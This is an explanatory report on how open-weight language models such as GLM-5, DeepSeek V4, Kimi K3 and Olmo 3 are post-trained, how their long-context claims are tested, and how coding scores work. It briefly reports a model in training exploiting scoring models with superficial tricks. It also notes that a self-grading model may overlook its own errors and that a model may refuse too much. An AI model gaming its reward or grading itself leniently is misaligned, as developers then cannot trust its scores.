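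In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older approach, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict people's preferences, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. NVIDIA published the reward model it used for RLHF on *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), so outsiders can test which answers get high scores.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

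In the third stage the model writes its own attempts at a task. A program grades them, for example by comparing a final answer with the right one or by running tests on code. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Ai2 all use versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. If Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i out of G attempts, the attempt's advantage is

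Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a mathematics problem and gets 2 right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the two right attempts more likely and those in the six wrong attempts less likely.

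A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when correct attempts are rarer, so if only 1 of the 8 were right, its advantage would be about +2.65. If all 8 were right or all 8 wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from them, so Ai2 removes such groups. Developers therefore need problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Z.ai kept the mathematics and science problems that its older GLM-4.7 model solved rarely or never but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could solve.

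Z.ai also limits how much one update can change a token's probability. The update stops raising the probability of a token in a good attempt once it is 28% higher than when the model wrote the token, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a bad attempt once it has fallen by 20%. *GLM-5* gives these limits and the group size of 32.

Small engineering details can decide whether this training works. GLM-5's architecture selects which earlier tokens the model attends to, and Z.ai found that some fast routines for this selection gave slightly different results from run to run. With these routines, performance collapsed after a few RL steps. Z.ai switched to a slower routine that always gives the same result. Someone who copied the algorithm without this detail could easily conclude that it doesn't work.

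Many requests, such as writing a speech, have no answer that a simple program can check. For these, Z.ai combines fixed rules, trained models that output a score, and language models that judge the answer. It says the scoring models are efficient but easier for the model in training to exploit with superficial tricks, while the judges are harder to exploit but less consistent. DeepSeek dropped separate scoring models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained grades the answers itself against written criteria, and RL improves its grading as well. DeepSeek says this works with little human annotation. When grading, the model may overlook the same mistakes it makes when writing, and outsiders can't easily assess this risk without the criteria and the graded answers.

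### Merging specialists

DeepSeek trains separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, each with SFT and then GRPO. It combines more than ten of them through on-policy distillation, which replaces the mixed RL stage of its previous model. The new model, called the student, writes a response, and the training software looks up what probabilities a specialist would have given to each possible next token. With specialists E₁, …, E_N and weights w₁, …, w_N, the loss is

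L_OPD(θ) = w₁ × D_KL(p_θ ‖ p_E₁) + … + w_N × D_KL(p_θ ‖ p_E_N)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from a specialist's and is zero when they are the same.

Z.ai uses a simpler version at the end of GLM-5's training to restore skills that later stages had damaged. The teachers are earlier checkpoints of the model, and each token's advantage is log(p_teacher / p_student). If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is about +0.69; with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, it is about −1.39. The student gets feedback on every token, so one attempt per prompt is enough.

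Other developers also use distillation in post-training. *Kimi K3 — Research Notes* (2026), a third-party summary of Moonshot's technical report, says that after SFT, Moonshot trained nine specialist models, each for one combination of subject and reasoning effort, and distilled them into a single model. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta distils before the final RL stage.

Post-training may also prepare a model for low numerical precision. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 for 4-bit weights from SFT onwards, and DeepSeek did the same for V4's experts during post-training. DeepSeek also generated its RL attempts with the 4-bit weights, so that the model behaved in training as it would in use. A third party's 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model has not been trained for the lower precision.

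### How much the documents disclose

| Model | Post-training stages | What the developer discloses about the data |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | RL similar to that for OpenAI's o3 | Problems from coding, mathematics, science and other fields |
| Kimi K3 | SFT, RL on nine specialists, distillation | No datasets named in the card |
| DeepSeek V4 | SFT and RL on each specialist, distillation | Broad domains |
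| GLM-5 | SFT, several RL stages, distillation | Categories, some public sources and a few sizes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | SFT, RL, distillation from specialists | Datasets and recipes published |
| Olmo 3 Think | SFT, DPO, RL | Datasets published, with a count for each source |

OpenAI gives the least detail of the six developers, too little for anyone to repeat gpt-oss's training. Z.ai and DeepSeek explain their algorithms well, sometimes down to individual settings, but outsiders can't rerun the training without the data. The paper *DeepSeek-V4* came out in June 2026, before the 0813 version of V4 Pro that Z.ai tested in August, and the paper *GLM-5* came out before GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

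Ai2's disclosure is of a different kind. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, it lists 2,268,468 SFT examples by source, including about 753,000 in mathematics and 83,000 based on real conversations with chatbots. It names the models that wrote the answers. It also reports scores after each stage, from which readers can see what each one did:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
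| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (coding) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |

Nearly all the improvement in coding comes from DPO, and the improvement in instruction following comes from RL. A final score alone would not show which stage produced each improvement.

Other researchers have used Ai2's data to repeat parts of the training. *WildTrace* (2026), which studies how to detect whether a model was trained on particular data, reran all three stages using the published datasets for the instruction-following version of Olmo 3. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs to post-train its own models, without RL.

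Post-training is hard to reproduce exactly, even with public code. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeated the post-training of OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model. Its DPO settings and step count (2,905) matched Ai2's logged run. In SFT, however, Ai2 had summed the loss over all response tokens, while the rerun averaged it within each batch of two examples, which gives a token more weight when the responses in its batch are short. The researchers could find this difference because Ai2 had published its training logs. Anyone who reran GLM-5's training and got a different result would have no such logs to check.

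NVIDIA is the other large exception. With *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it released the base models, the post-trained models, the datasets for both phases and the training recipes.

### GLM-5.3: what two sets of weights can show

Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and is better only because of post-training.

Outsiders can check the shared base quite well by comparing the two sets of weights. A simple measure is the relative distance

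d = ‖θ₅.₃ − θ₅.₂‖ / ‖θ₅.₂‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Two networks trained separately from random starting points would have nearly unrelated weights, and d would be about √2 ≈ 1.4 if the weights were of similar size. Models that share a base normally differ far less. A small d across the large weight matrices would therefore be strong evidence that one model descends from the other or that both descend from a common ancestor.

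They can also check the improvement by running both models on the same tasks, preferably private ones, with the same harness and reasoning effort.

The weights are much weaker evidence of the cause. A small distance could come from more pretraining of the old base as well as from post-training, and the boundary between the two is blurred. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA started from the base of Nemotron 3 Super, trained it on another trillion tokens of distillation, and later added 65 billion tokens of software-engineering data in a stage that it calls mid-training. That stage alone raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 48.4% to 61.8% in one harness, when versions with and without it received the same experimental SFT. If Z.ai had run a similar stage and counted it as post-training, outsiders probably couldn't tell from the weights.

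Outsiders cannot tell which training data produced GLM-5.3's improvement over the older model, because they have both models but not the data. Finding out takes a controlled experiment. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes one in which researchers trained five adapters (small sets of added weights) on the same model, each with a different dataset. The adapter trained on tool use made the model much more likely to look for information before acting. On AutomationBench, the share of tasks in which the model never opened the inbox or the messaging app Slack fell from 74.3% to 41.2%. The researchers could attribute this change to the dataset because everything else stayed the same.

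This matters most for GLM-5.3, whose cyber capability Z.ai called "emergent" and said grew faster than expected as it scaled up post-training. The improvement would be unsurprising if the training included many security tasks. If it included almost none, general coding practice may be enough to produce dangerous skills, which would be more worrying for every developer. Outsiders would need at least a list of the training tasks to tell which is true.

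### Chat templates, system prompts and reasoning effort

An instruction-tuned model's behavior depends on its chat template as well as its weights. The template turns a conversation into the single sequence of tokens that the model reads, using special tokens to mark where each message begins and who wrote it. The developer uses this format throughout post-training, so small departures from it can break tool use.

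OpenAI trained gpt-oss with harmony, a template that sorts the model's output into channels. Reasoning goes into the analysis channel, most tool calls into commentary, and the answer to the user into final. Software that ignored the channels would mix the reasoning with the answer. OpenAI says correct use of the format is "critical" for getting the best results.

A system prompt is text that the developer or operator puts before the conversation, such as the rules for a customer-service assistant. DeepSeek V4's highest reasoning setting works partly by inserting a system-prompt instruction that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." DeepSeek also trained its specialists for the different settings with different length limits and penalties, so the same instruction would probably have less effect on another model.

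Developers also disagree about what should happen to the model's earlier reasoning when a conversation continues:

| Model | Reasoning settings | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | low, medium (default), high | Remove it |
| Kimi K3 | low, high, max (default) | Always keep it |
| GLM-5.3 | low, high, max (default) | Kept by default, but Z.ai recommends clearing it for chat |
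| DeepSeek V4 | none, high, max | Keep it when the model uses tools, remove it otherwise |

A harness that treats every model alike will run some of them against their developers' instructions. For example, DeepSeek warns that V4 may discard its earlier reasoning in harnesses, such as Terminus, that pass a tool's results to the model as if the user had typed them. DeepSeek recommends turning reasoning off with these harnesses, but evaluators who do so test the model in a weaker mode.

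The available settings can also change after release. When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a service, it offered only the maximum effort level and promised to add the two lower levels later.

In *Medmarks* (2026), an independent set of medical benchmarks, both sizes of gpt-oss did better with the effort setting on high than on medium, the default. At high effort, gpt-oss-120b ranked eleventh on the part of the suite with checkable answers, ahead of similar-sized or larger models such as GLM-4.5 Air and MiniMax M2. gpt-oss also wrote more reasoning on questions it got wrong, which the researchers call "overthinking". But harder questions would produce the same pattern even if the extra reasoning helped, so this isn't good evidence that shorter reasoning would give better answers.

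### Measuring instruction following

The standard early test of instruction following is IFEval, which Google researchers published in 2023. Each prompt contains requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas, and the score is the share of requirements the model meets. The test is cheap to run and needs no human judge, but it doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

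IFEval is also easy to train for. In one experiment, Ai2 trained a model on 100,000 general reasoning examples and got an IFEval score of 35.7. Adding as many as 100,000 examples from a dataset of requests with precise constraints raised the score to 70.4. A high score may therefore reflect the training data more than how well the model understands users.

IFBench, a newer test, keeps the automatic checking but uses different kinds of constraints, so a model can't do well just by practising the ones in IFEval. Ai2 ran both tests on its own model and several others of similar size, with the same software and three runs per model:

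| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 88.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 87.4 | 37.1 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 86.0 | 34.6 |
| Qwen 3 VL 8B Thinking | 85.5 | 40.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 59.6 | 16.7 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 51.7 | 23.0 |

Ai2 made these measurements, so they are external for every model except Olmo, although Ai2 competes with the other developers. The top four models are within three points of each other on IFEval. The test has 541 prompts, so a score of 87% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and most of those differences could be chance. All four models' IFBench scores are less than half their IFEval scores, which shows how much their IFEval results depend on familiar kinds of constraints.

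Training can still improve how well a model follows unfamiliar constraints. RL raised Olmo's score by 13.3 points on IFBench, which tests such constraints, and by 12.3 points on IFEval. But Ai2 researchers created both Olmo and IFBench, and Olmo's training included constraints from the same line of work, so an independent test would be more convincing.

MultiChallenge measures whether a model keeps following instructions over several turns. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* found that the original model often answered the latest message but failed to follow a requirement from an earlier one. Training on requests with constraints raised its score by 8.3 points, even though every training example had only one turn.

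The benchmark tables in the cards for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 include none of these tests. The cards concentrate on coding and agentic tasks, which require following instructions but which a model can fail for many other reasons. Neither developer gives a figure for how well its model sticks to a format or remembers a rule.

### Undisclosed data and annotators

NVIDIA (2026) hosts Kimi K3 on its website and wrote a separate model card for it. The card lists the size of the text and image training data, how Moonshot collected the data and how it labelled them all as "Undisclosed". NVIDIA explains that Moonshot's card doesn't name the pretraining datasets or the methods, so the label records what that card omits and isn't evidence that Moonshot refused to answer. The fields still help readers notice a gap they could easily overlook in Moonshot's own card.

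Developers say even less about the people who write or judge training examples. Z.ai worked with outside annotation companies on mathematics and science problems and on questions that require tools. It also used answers by human experts as examples of good style, because it found that training only on AI-written text makes a model wordy and formulaic. But in describing these stages, Z.ai doesn't name the companies or say how many people took part or what instructions they had. The instructions matter because annotators who prefer confident answers, for example, may teach a model to sound confident when it is wrong.

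The third gap is that some developers disclose using text written by other AI models but not which models wrote it. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) mentions synthetic instructions from "stronger teacher models". *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for Korean and English, says that some of its short answers came from open-source models.

Ai2, an American non-profit, names the models that generated training data for Olmo 3 Think. Many of the mathematics and coding answers came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the answers to chat and safety prompts from DeepSeek R1, and the tests for checking code from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Olmo 3 Think therefore learned how to respond to harmful requests partly from a Chinese company's model. Ai2 removed examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values, evidently to keep those values from carrying over.

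Chae and colleagues call the lack of such information the "hidden heritage problem". If a model refuses too much or repeats another model's biases, people who build on it can't tell whether the behaviour comes from its developer's choices or from an older system. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card in which developers would list the upstream models and synthetic data that shaped the model.

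### Allegations of distillation

Distillation is uncontroversial when a company uses its own specialist models as teachers, but some Chinese developers are accused of training on the outputs of American companies' closed models. On-policy distillation is poorly suited to this because it needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student generated, and closed services generally return little more than their own text. A developer would more likely collect a closed model's answers and use them for SFT.

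The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that Kimi K3 may rely on distillation. Its evidence is that K3 comes close to the best closed models on popular benchmarks but falls well behind in mathematics and in the British AI Security Institute's cyber tests. Distillation could produce this pattern if K3 copied good answers to common kinds of questions without acquiring the ability behind them.

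This is weak evidence of distillation, and The Decoder says only that the gaps "could suggest" it. Tuning on public benchmarks or doing less RL on cyber tasks would produce the same pattern. Stronger evidence would be a closed developer's records linking large numbers of requests to a competitor's accounts. Near-identical passages in the two models' answers would also help, though they might come from AI-written text that the developer unintentionally collected from the web.

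Asking a model who made it is not a reliable test of whether it was trained on another model's outputs either. Ai2 deletes training examples that mention other developers and adds a few hundred that teach Olmo its identity. After such cleaning, a model trained on another model's outputs would be unlikely to name that model's developer. A model that was not deliberately distilled might still name a competitor whose chatbot conversations are common online.

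Developers' own reports can leave it unclear whether a model was trained on answers from another company's model. *GLM-5* calls GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro "teacher models", but in that passage Z.ai used them only to identify problems that were difficult but solvable, which doesn't require training on their answers. According to the third-party summary of Moonshot's report, K3's teachers in the last stage of training were specialist models from its own training run. Those specialists first went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the summary doesn't identify who or what wrote the example answers.

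## Stated and usable context length

A model card usually gives the context length as a single number. For Kimi K3 it is 1,048,576 tokens, or roughly eight novels. Readers tend to take this as the amount of text the model can make use of, but the number can stand for any of four lengths:

- Accepted length: the longest input the software will process, which the developer sets in the model's configuration file.
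- Training length: the longest texts on which the developer trained the model.
- Served length: the longest request that a particular host allows.
- Effective context length: the longest input at which the model still performs a given task above a stated threshold.

Anyone can look up the accepted length, but it is weak evidence about the other three. A developer could easily change the setting to ten million tokens without improving how well the model handles long text.

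The table compares the first three lengths for the main models. IntuitionLabs' *Kimi K3 Long-Context Evaluation* (2026), a consultancy's article, quotes the training lengths for Kimi K3 from Moonshot's technical report. The GLM-5.2 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, which summarizes Z.ai's configuration file and announcements.

| Model | Accepted length | Training lengths | Developer's service |
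|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,048,576 | 8K to 64K, then 256K to 1M | 1M |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1M | 4K, 16K, 64K, 1M | 1M, output up to 384K (September 2026) |
| GLM-5.2 | 1,048,576 | 128K | 1M, output up to 128K |

*DeepSeek-V4* lists the model's training lengths but not how much text DeepSeek used at each, so V4 may have trained on million-token texts only briefly. Moonshot says that for its longest-context training stage, it built artificial tasks that a model can solve only by using information from across the whole million tokens. The 128K figure for GLM-5.2 is the length at which Z.ai introduced a new attention method. Z.ai may well have trained on longer texts afterwards, but SemiAnalysis doesn't list a training length above 128K.

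A model can accept much longer texts than it was trained on. In April 2025 Meta advertised a context window of 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which it had trained on texts of up to 256,000 tokens. That month, The Decoder reported that Scout answered about 16% of questions correctly in an independent test on stories of around 128,000 tokens.

### Why long inputs are hard

In an attention layer, the model computes three vectors for each token, called the query, the key and the value. To process token t, it compares the query q_t with the key k_s of each token s up to and including t, and turns the results into weights:

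w_ts = exp(q_t · k_s / √d) / Σ_r exp(q_t · k_r / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over the same tokens. The layer outputs the average of the values, weighted by w. The weights add up to 1, so each extra token leaves less weight for the others.

Suppose one earlier token holds the answer to a question, and its score q · k / √d is 10 higher than that of every other token. In a text of n tokens its weight is

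e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

If an attention head scores one relevant token 10 points above all the others, which score equally, softmax gives that token 84% of the attention weight at 4,096 tokens, 14% at 131,072 and 2% at 1,048,576. The model can compensate by learning to separate relevant from irrelevant tokens more sharply, but it probably needs training on long texts to do so. Real documents are also harder than this example because they contain many passages that nearly match the relevant one.

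Another problem is that an attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer) has to distribute its full weight even when no earlier token is useful. Heads often put it on the first token, which is called an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on a 15-billion-parameter model in which 46.7% of the attention went to the first token. Adding a gate that lets a head output nothing reduced this to 4.8%. On RULER, a long-context test, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128K tokens, compared with 31.7 for the ungated one.

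Kimi K3 has such gates in its full-attention layers, so the experiment gives some reason to expect it to handle long inputs better than older designs. The experiment stopped at 128K tokens, so it is not strong evidence about performance at a million. Rizwan and colleagues trained four models of about a million parameters each and did not reproduce the gate's published effect at that scale.

### Position encoding and its extension

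The comparison of queries with keys takes no account of word order, so most models add information about position. The usual method is rotary position embedding (RoPE). It groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. For a token at position m, the angle of pair j is

m × b^(−2j/r), for j = 0, 1, …, r/2 − 1

where r is how many numbers the model rotates and b is a constant called the base. After the rotation, the score for two tokens depends on how far apart they are and not on where in the text they stand. The first pairs turn quickly and distinguish neighbouring tokens, while the last pairs turn so slowly that they can tell a distance of a thousand tokens from one of a hundred thousand.

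A model that uses rotary position embeddings often fails on inputs longer than its training texts because the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions reach angles that did not occur in training. Developers address this by raising the rotary base, which slows the slow pairs a great deal and the fast pairs hardly at all, and then training the model further on longer texts.

Z.ai raised the base from 1 million in GLM-5.1 to 8 million in GLM-5.2, according to SemiAnalysis, and the accepted length rose from 200K to 1,048,576 tokens. GLM-5.2 rotates 64 numbers (r = 64). With the old base, its slowest pair would need about 4.1 million tokens for a full turn, so it would turn about 18° over 200K tokens but more than 90° over 1,048,576. With the new base, a full turn takes about 31 million tokens, and the pair turns only 12° over the whole window. Its angles therefore stay within the range it covered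 in GLM-5.1. This makes the extension plausible but does not show that GLM-5.2 can find a fact a million tokens back.

Kimi K3 has no position encoding. Most of its layers process the text in order and let older information fade, which is how the model represents word order. Moonshot therefore had no rotary position encoding to rescale when it lengthened the context window, but it still had to train the model on long texts.

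### The memory a long input needs

While a model writes, the software keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. This store is the key-value cache. In an ordinary model, its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × dimension × bytes per number

A hypothetical model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 245,760 bytes of key-value cache per token, where the first 2 counts one key and one value. That is 30 GiB for an input of 131,072 tokens and 240 GiB for one of 1,048,576. Two H200 chips would barely hold the larger cache for one user, even without the model's weights.

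Computation grows even faster, because the model compares each token with all earlier ones. Eight times as many tokens require about 64 times as many comparisons. The developers of the three models in the table reduced these requirements in different ways.

### Sparse, compressed and linear attention

GLM-5.2 uses sparse attention. A small component called an indexer uses little computation to score all earlier tokens and picks 2,048 of them, and the main attention is computed over only those. At the full window, that is one token in 512. The indexer still has to process the whole text, so Z.ai runs it once per group of four layers and reuses the selection. Z.ai says this cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a million tokens.

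Sparse attention alone doesn't shrink the cache, because a later token may attend to any earlier one. GLM-5.2 reduces the cache by storing a compressed vector instead of full keys and values. The sizes in its configuration file imply 576 numbers per token in each of 78 layers. At 2 bytes per number, the cache for the full window takes about 88 GiB.

DeepSeek V4 Pro also compresses the text. About half of its layers merge every 4 tokens into one cache entry, and an indexer picks 1,024 of these entries to read. The other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read all the entries. A million-token input becomes about 262,000 entries in the first type of layer and 8,192 in the second. Both types also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed.

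DeepSeek says the resulting cache is about 2% of the size needed by a common design that, like the invented model, has 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and uses 2 bytes per number. Its own figures support this. Each entry takes 576 bytes, which is 144 bytes per token when it covers 4 tokens and 4.5 when it covers 128. The average is about 74 bytes per token per layer, or 1.8% of the invented model's 4,096. The indexer's data would add a little. At 2%, the 240 GiB would shrink to about 5 GiB.

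Outsiders can inspect this kind of claim once the weights are public. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) includes experiments on the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash and reports that the model has 21 layers that select 512 entries and 20 that read the 128-to-1 cache, which agrees with DeepSeek's description.

Of Kimi K3's 93 attention layers, 24 use full attention and 69 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a form of linear attention. A KDA layer does not keep a record of each token. It has a matrix S of fixed size, which it updates whenever a token with key k and value v comes in:

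S′ = Diag(a) × S_old

S_new = S′ + β × k × (v − S′ᵀk)ᵀ

The first line shrinks each row of the matrix by its own factor in a, so old information fades. In the second line, S′ᵀk is the value the matrix currently holds for this key, and the layer writes in a fraction β of the difference between that value and the new one. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on another model with KDA, explains that the layer corrects what it has stored rather than simply replacing it.

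The cache of a KDA layer is the same size after a million tokens as after a thousand. If the invented model used linear attention in the same proportion as K3, its cache would fall from 240 GiB to about 62 GiB plus the fixed-size matrices. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives a similar saving of up to 75% for Kimi Linear, Moonshot's experimental model from 2025.

A fixed matrix can't hold every detail of a long text. A row multiplied by 0.999 at each token has lost nearly everything after 10,000 tokens, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005. K3 presumably depends on its 24 full-attention layers to recover an exact name or number from far back. In the other two designs, an indexer may miss the one token that matters, and merging 128 tokens into one entry may blur it. This doesn't show that the models fail at long range, but it does mean that a large context window with a small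 cache needs testing.

### Why a host may serve less

Hosts share each server among many users, and long requests leave less memory for short ones. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, and GLM-5.2's 8-bit weights take up about 750. The rest can hold about four requests at the full window, or 32 at 128K tokens, if the cache uses 16-bit numbers. A host that rarely gets million-token requests can earn more by setting a lower limit.

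Moonshot charges the same price per token for Kimi K3 at any context length. According to IntuitionLabs, OpenAI doubles the input price of its closed model GPT-6 Astra above 272,000 tokens. NVIDIA lists the full 1,048,576-token context for its trial service of Kimi K3.

A request may also fail at a length the service officially supports. DeepSeek left GPT-5.4 out of its million-token tests because the service didn't respond to many of the requests. The model's output takes up part of the window too, so leaving GLM-5.2 its full 128K tokens for reasoning and answering limits the input to about 917,000 tokens. Some software shortens long inputs without warning, so a tester who uses a host should check how many tokens the model received.

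### How evaluators test long contexts

The oldest and easiest test is the needle in a haystack. The tester plants an unrelated sentence, such as "The code for the blue door is 4182", somewhere in a long text and asks the model for the code. The test has no agreed threshold, but people generally expect a score near 100% at every length and position. Rizwan and colleagues note that strong models now reach the top of the scale. A failure is still informative, but a pass is weak evidence that a model can do harder work, because the question and the planted sentence share distinctive words.

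A model's accuracy depends on where a fact appears in the text as well as on the text's length. Earlier research found that models answer best when the fact they need is near the start or end and worst when it is in the middle. Rizwan and colleagues propose reporting a "recency gap", which is the score for facts in the last quarter of the text minus the score for facts in the first. A model that scores 95% for the last quarter and 75% for the first has a gap of 20 percentage points, which would not show in an average over all positions.

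RULER, which NVIDIA researchers published in 2024, extends the needle test to 13 tasks. The model may have to find several planted facts, follow a chain of variables, or work out which words occur most often. The threshold for effective length is 85.6%, the score Llama 2 7B got at 4,096 tokens. By this standard, the gated model that scored 58.8 at 128K has an effective length below 128K. So does Kimi Linear, for which Moonshot reports 84.3 at 128K in *Kimi Linear*, though it misses the threshold by only 1.3 points and a single cut-off can exaggerate such a small difference.

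NoLiMa, from 2025, removes the words shared by the question and the passage that answers it. For example, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be who has been to Dresden. The model has to connect the opera house to Dresden, since searching for the word would not help. NoLiMa defines effective length as the longest at which a model keeps at least 85% of its score on short texts, so a model that scores 90 on short texts would need at least 76.5. In the original results, most models had fallen below half their short-text score by 32,000 tokens, the longest length tested.

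Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) uses a long conversation in which the user makes nearly the same request several times, such as asking for a poem about rain. The model must then reproduce a specific one, such as the third poem. The score measures how similar its answer is to the right text, so a score of 80 does not mean that 80% of the answers were right. More repetitions make the test much harder. IntuitionLabs quotes OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which scored close to 100% with four similar passages but 77.0% with eight, between 128K and 256K tokens. MRCR has no official threshold either, so a reader who requires a score of 80 can get a very different effective length from the same results than one who requires 85.

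The hardest tests require reasoning over long documents or code. In AA-LCR, from Artificial Analysis, the model has to combine facts from several real documents, such as company reports. CorpusQA contains questions about a large collection of documents, and LongBench v2 includes questions about whole code repositories. These tests are closest to what users want, but a wrong answer may be due to poor reasoning rather than the length of the text. They also don't define a threshold for effective length. A tester could create one by asking the same questions with only the relevant passages and then with the full text, and measuring how much the score falls.

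### Results at 128K tokens and above

The newest open-weight models have very few independent results at these lengths. The best outside evidence comes from AA-LCR, whose original version uses document sets averaging about 100,000 tokens. Moonshot AI cites scores that Artificial Analysis measured in July 2026: 74.7 for Kimi K3, 71.3 for GLM-5.2, 74.3 for GPT-5.5 and 67.7 for Claude Opus 4.8. Moonshot chose which models to show.

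These scores are good evidence that K3 and GLM-5.2 can work with about 100,000 tokens roughly as well as leading closed models from the first half of 2026. They don't establish which of the two is better, because the original AA-LCR has only 100 questions, which gives a score of 74.7 a standard error of about 4.3 points, more than the gap between the two models. The scores also cover only a tenth of the advertised window. GLM-5.2's score may not apply to GLM-5.3, which has had different post-training.

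DeepSeek is the only one of the three developers to publish scores from dedicated tests at a million tokens:

| Model and reasoning setting | MRCR, 1M | CorpusQA, 1M |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, none | 44.7 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 83.3 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, max | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, max | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 76.3 | 53.8 |

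DeepSeek tested every model here itself, including its competitors'. The model card repeats the figures for V4 Pro at maximum effort and adds no new evidence. In the report, DeepSeek acknowledges that MRCR scores are stable only up to 128K, and that a decline "becomes visible" beyond it. V4 Pro scores clearly below Opus 4.6 on both tests.

The largest difference in the table comes from the reasoning setting. V4 Pro's MRCR score nearly doubles when it reasons before answering, so its effective context length depends on whether the user or host turns reasoning on. Turning it off to save money leaves the accepted length unchanged but makes the model much worse at using it.

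For tasks that involve searching the web for obscure facts, condensing a long conversation seems to work as well as using a longer context window. On BrowseComp, which tests this kind of search, Kimi K3 scored 90.4 with its full window of a million tokens and 91.2 when the software condensed the conversation once it reached 300,000 tokens. The test has 1,266 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points and the two are effectively equal.

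### Million-token claims without an outside test

No independent retrieval or reasoning result at a million tokens appears to be public for Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4. The developers' own evidence differs a good deal:

| Model | Developer's evidence at a million tokens | Nearest outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash | MRCR and CorpusQA scores | None at 128K or above |
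| Kimi K3 | BrowseComp with the full window | AA-LCR, about 100K |
| GLM-5.2 | Agent tests with a limit of 1M | AA-LCR, about 100K |
| GLM-5.3 | Agent tests with a limit of 1M | None at 128K or above |

As of 5 September 2026, IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, had found no independent needle-in-a-haystack tests of Kimi K3 at 500,000 or a million tokens, and no RULER, LongBench or MRCR scores from Moonshot. Its search could have missed something, but Rizwan and colleagues also observe that Moonshot's report gives benchmark scores at this length without measuring where the model's attention goes. They have published a plan to measure this on released weights, with the pass marks fixed in advance.

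GLM-5.3 has the least evidence on usable context length. None of the 16 rows in the benchmark table on Z.ai's card is a dedicated long-context test. Z.ai ran several of the agent tests with a limit of a million tokens, and an outside firm, Proximal, ran one, FrontierSWE. But an agent may finish its task long before reaching the limit. Even a run that filled the window would not show whether the model could still use what it had read at the start.

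Cost is a poor explanation for the lack of outside tests. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens, so one prompt that fills Kimi K3's window costs about $3.15. A needle test with ten questions at each of ten positions would cost about $315, plus a little for the answers, and less if the host caches repeated text.

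## Coding scores

Outsiders have tested open-weight models much more on coding than on long texts. In most coding benchmarks, the model writes code, and software runs it against tests that the model can't see. The benchmarks differ mainly in how much existing code the model has to understand and change.

### From single functions to whole repositories

In the simplest tests, such as HumanEval, the model writes one function. The prompt might ask for the second-largest number in a list, and a unit test (a small program that checks one piece of code) would check that the function returns 2 for the list 3, 1, 2. Even a test this small can be unfair if the prompt doesn't explain how to treat repeated numbers, because both 5 and 4 are then reasonable answers for the list 5, 5, 4.

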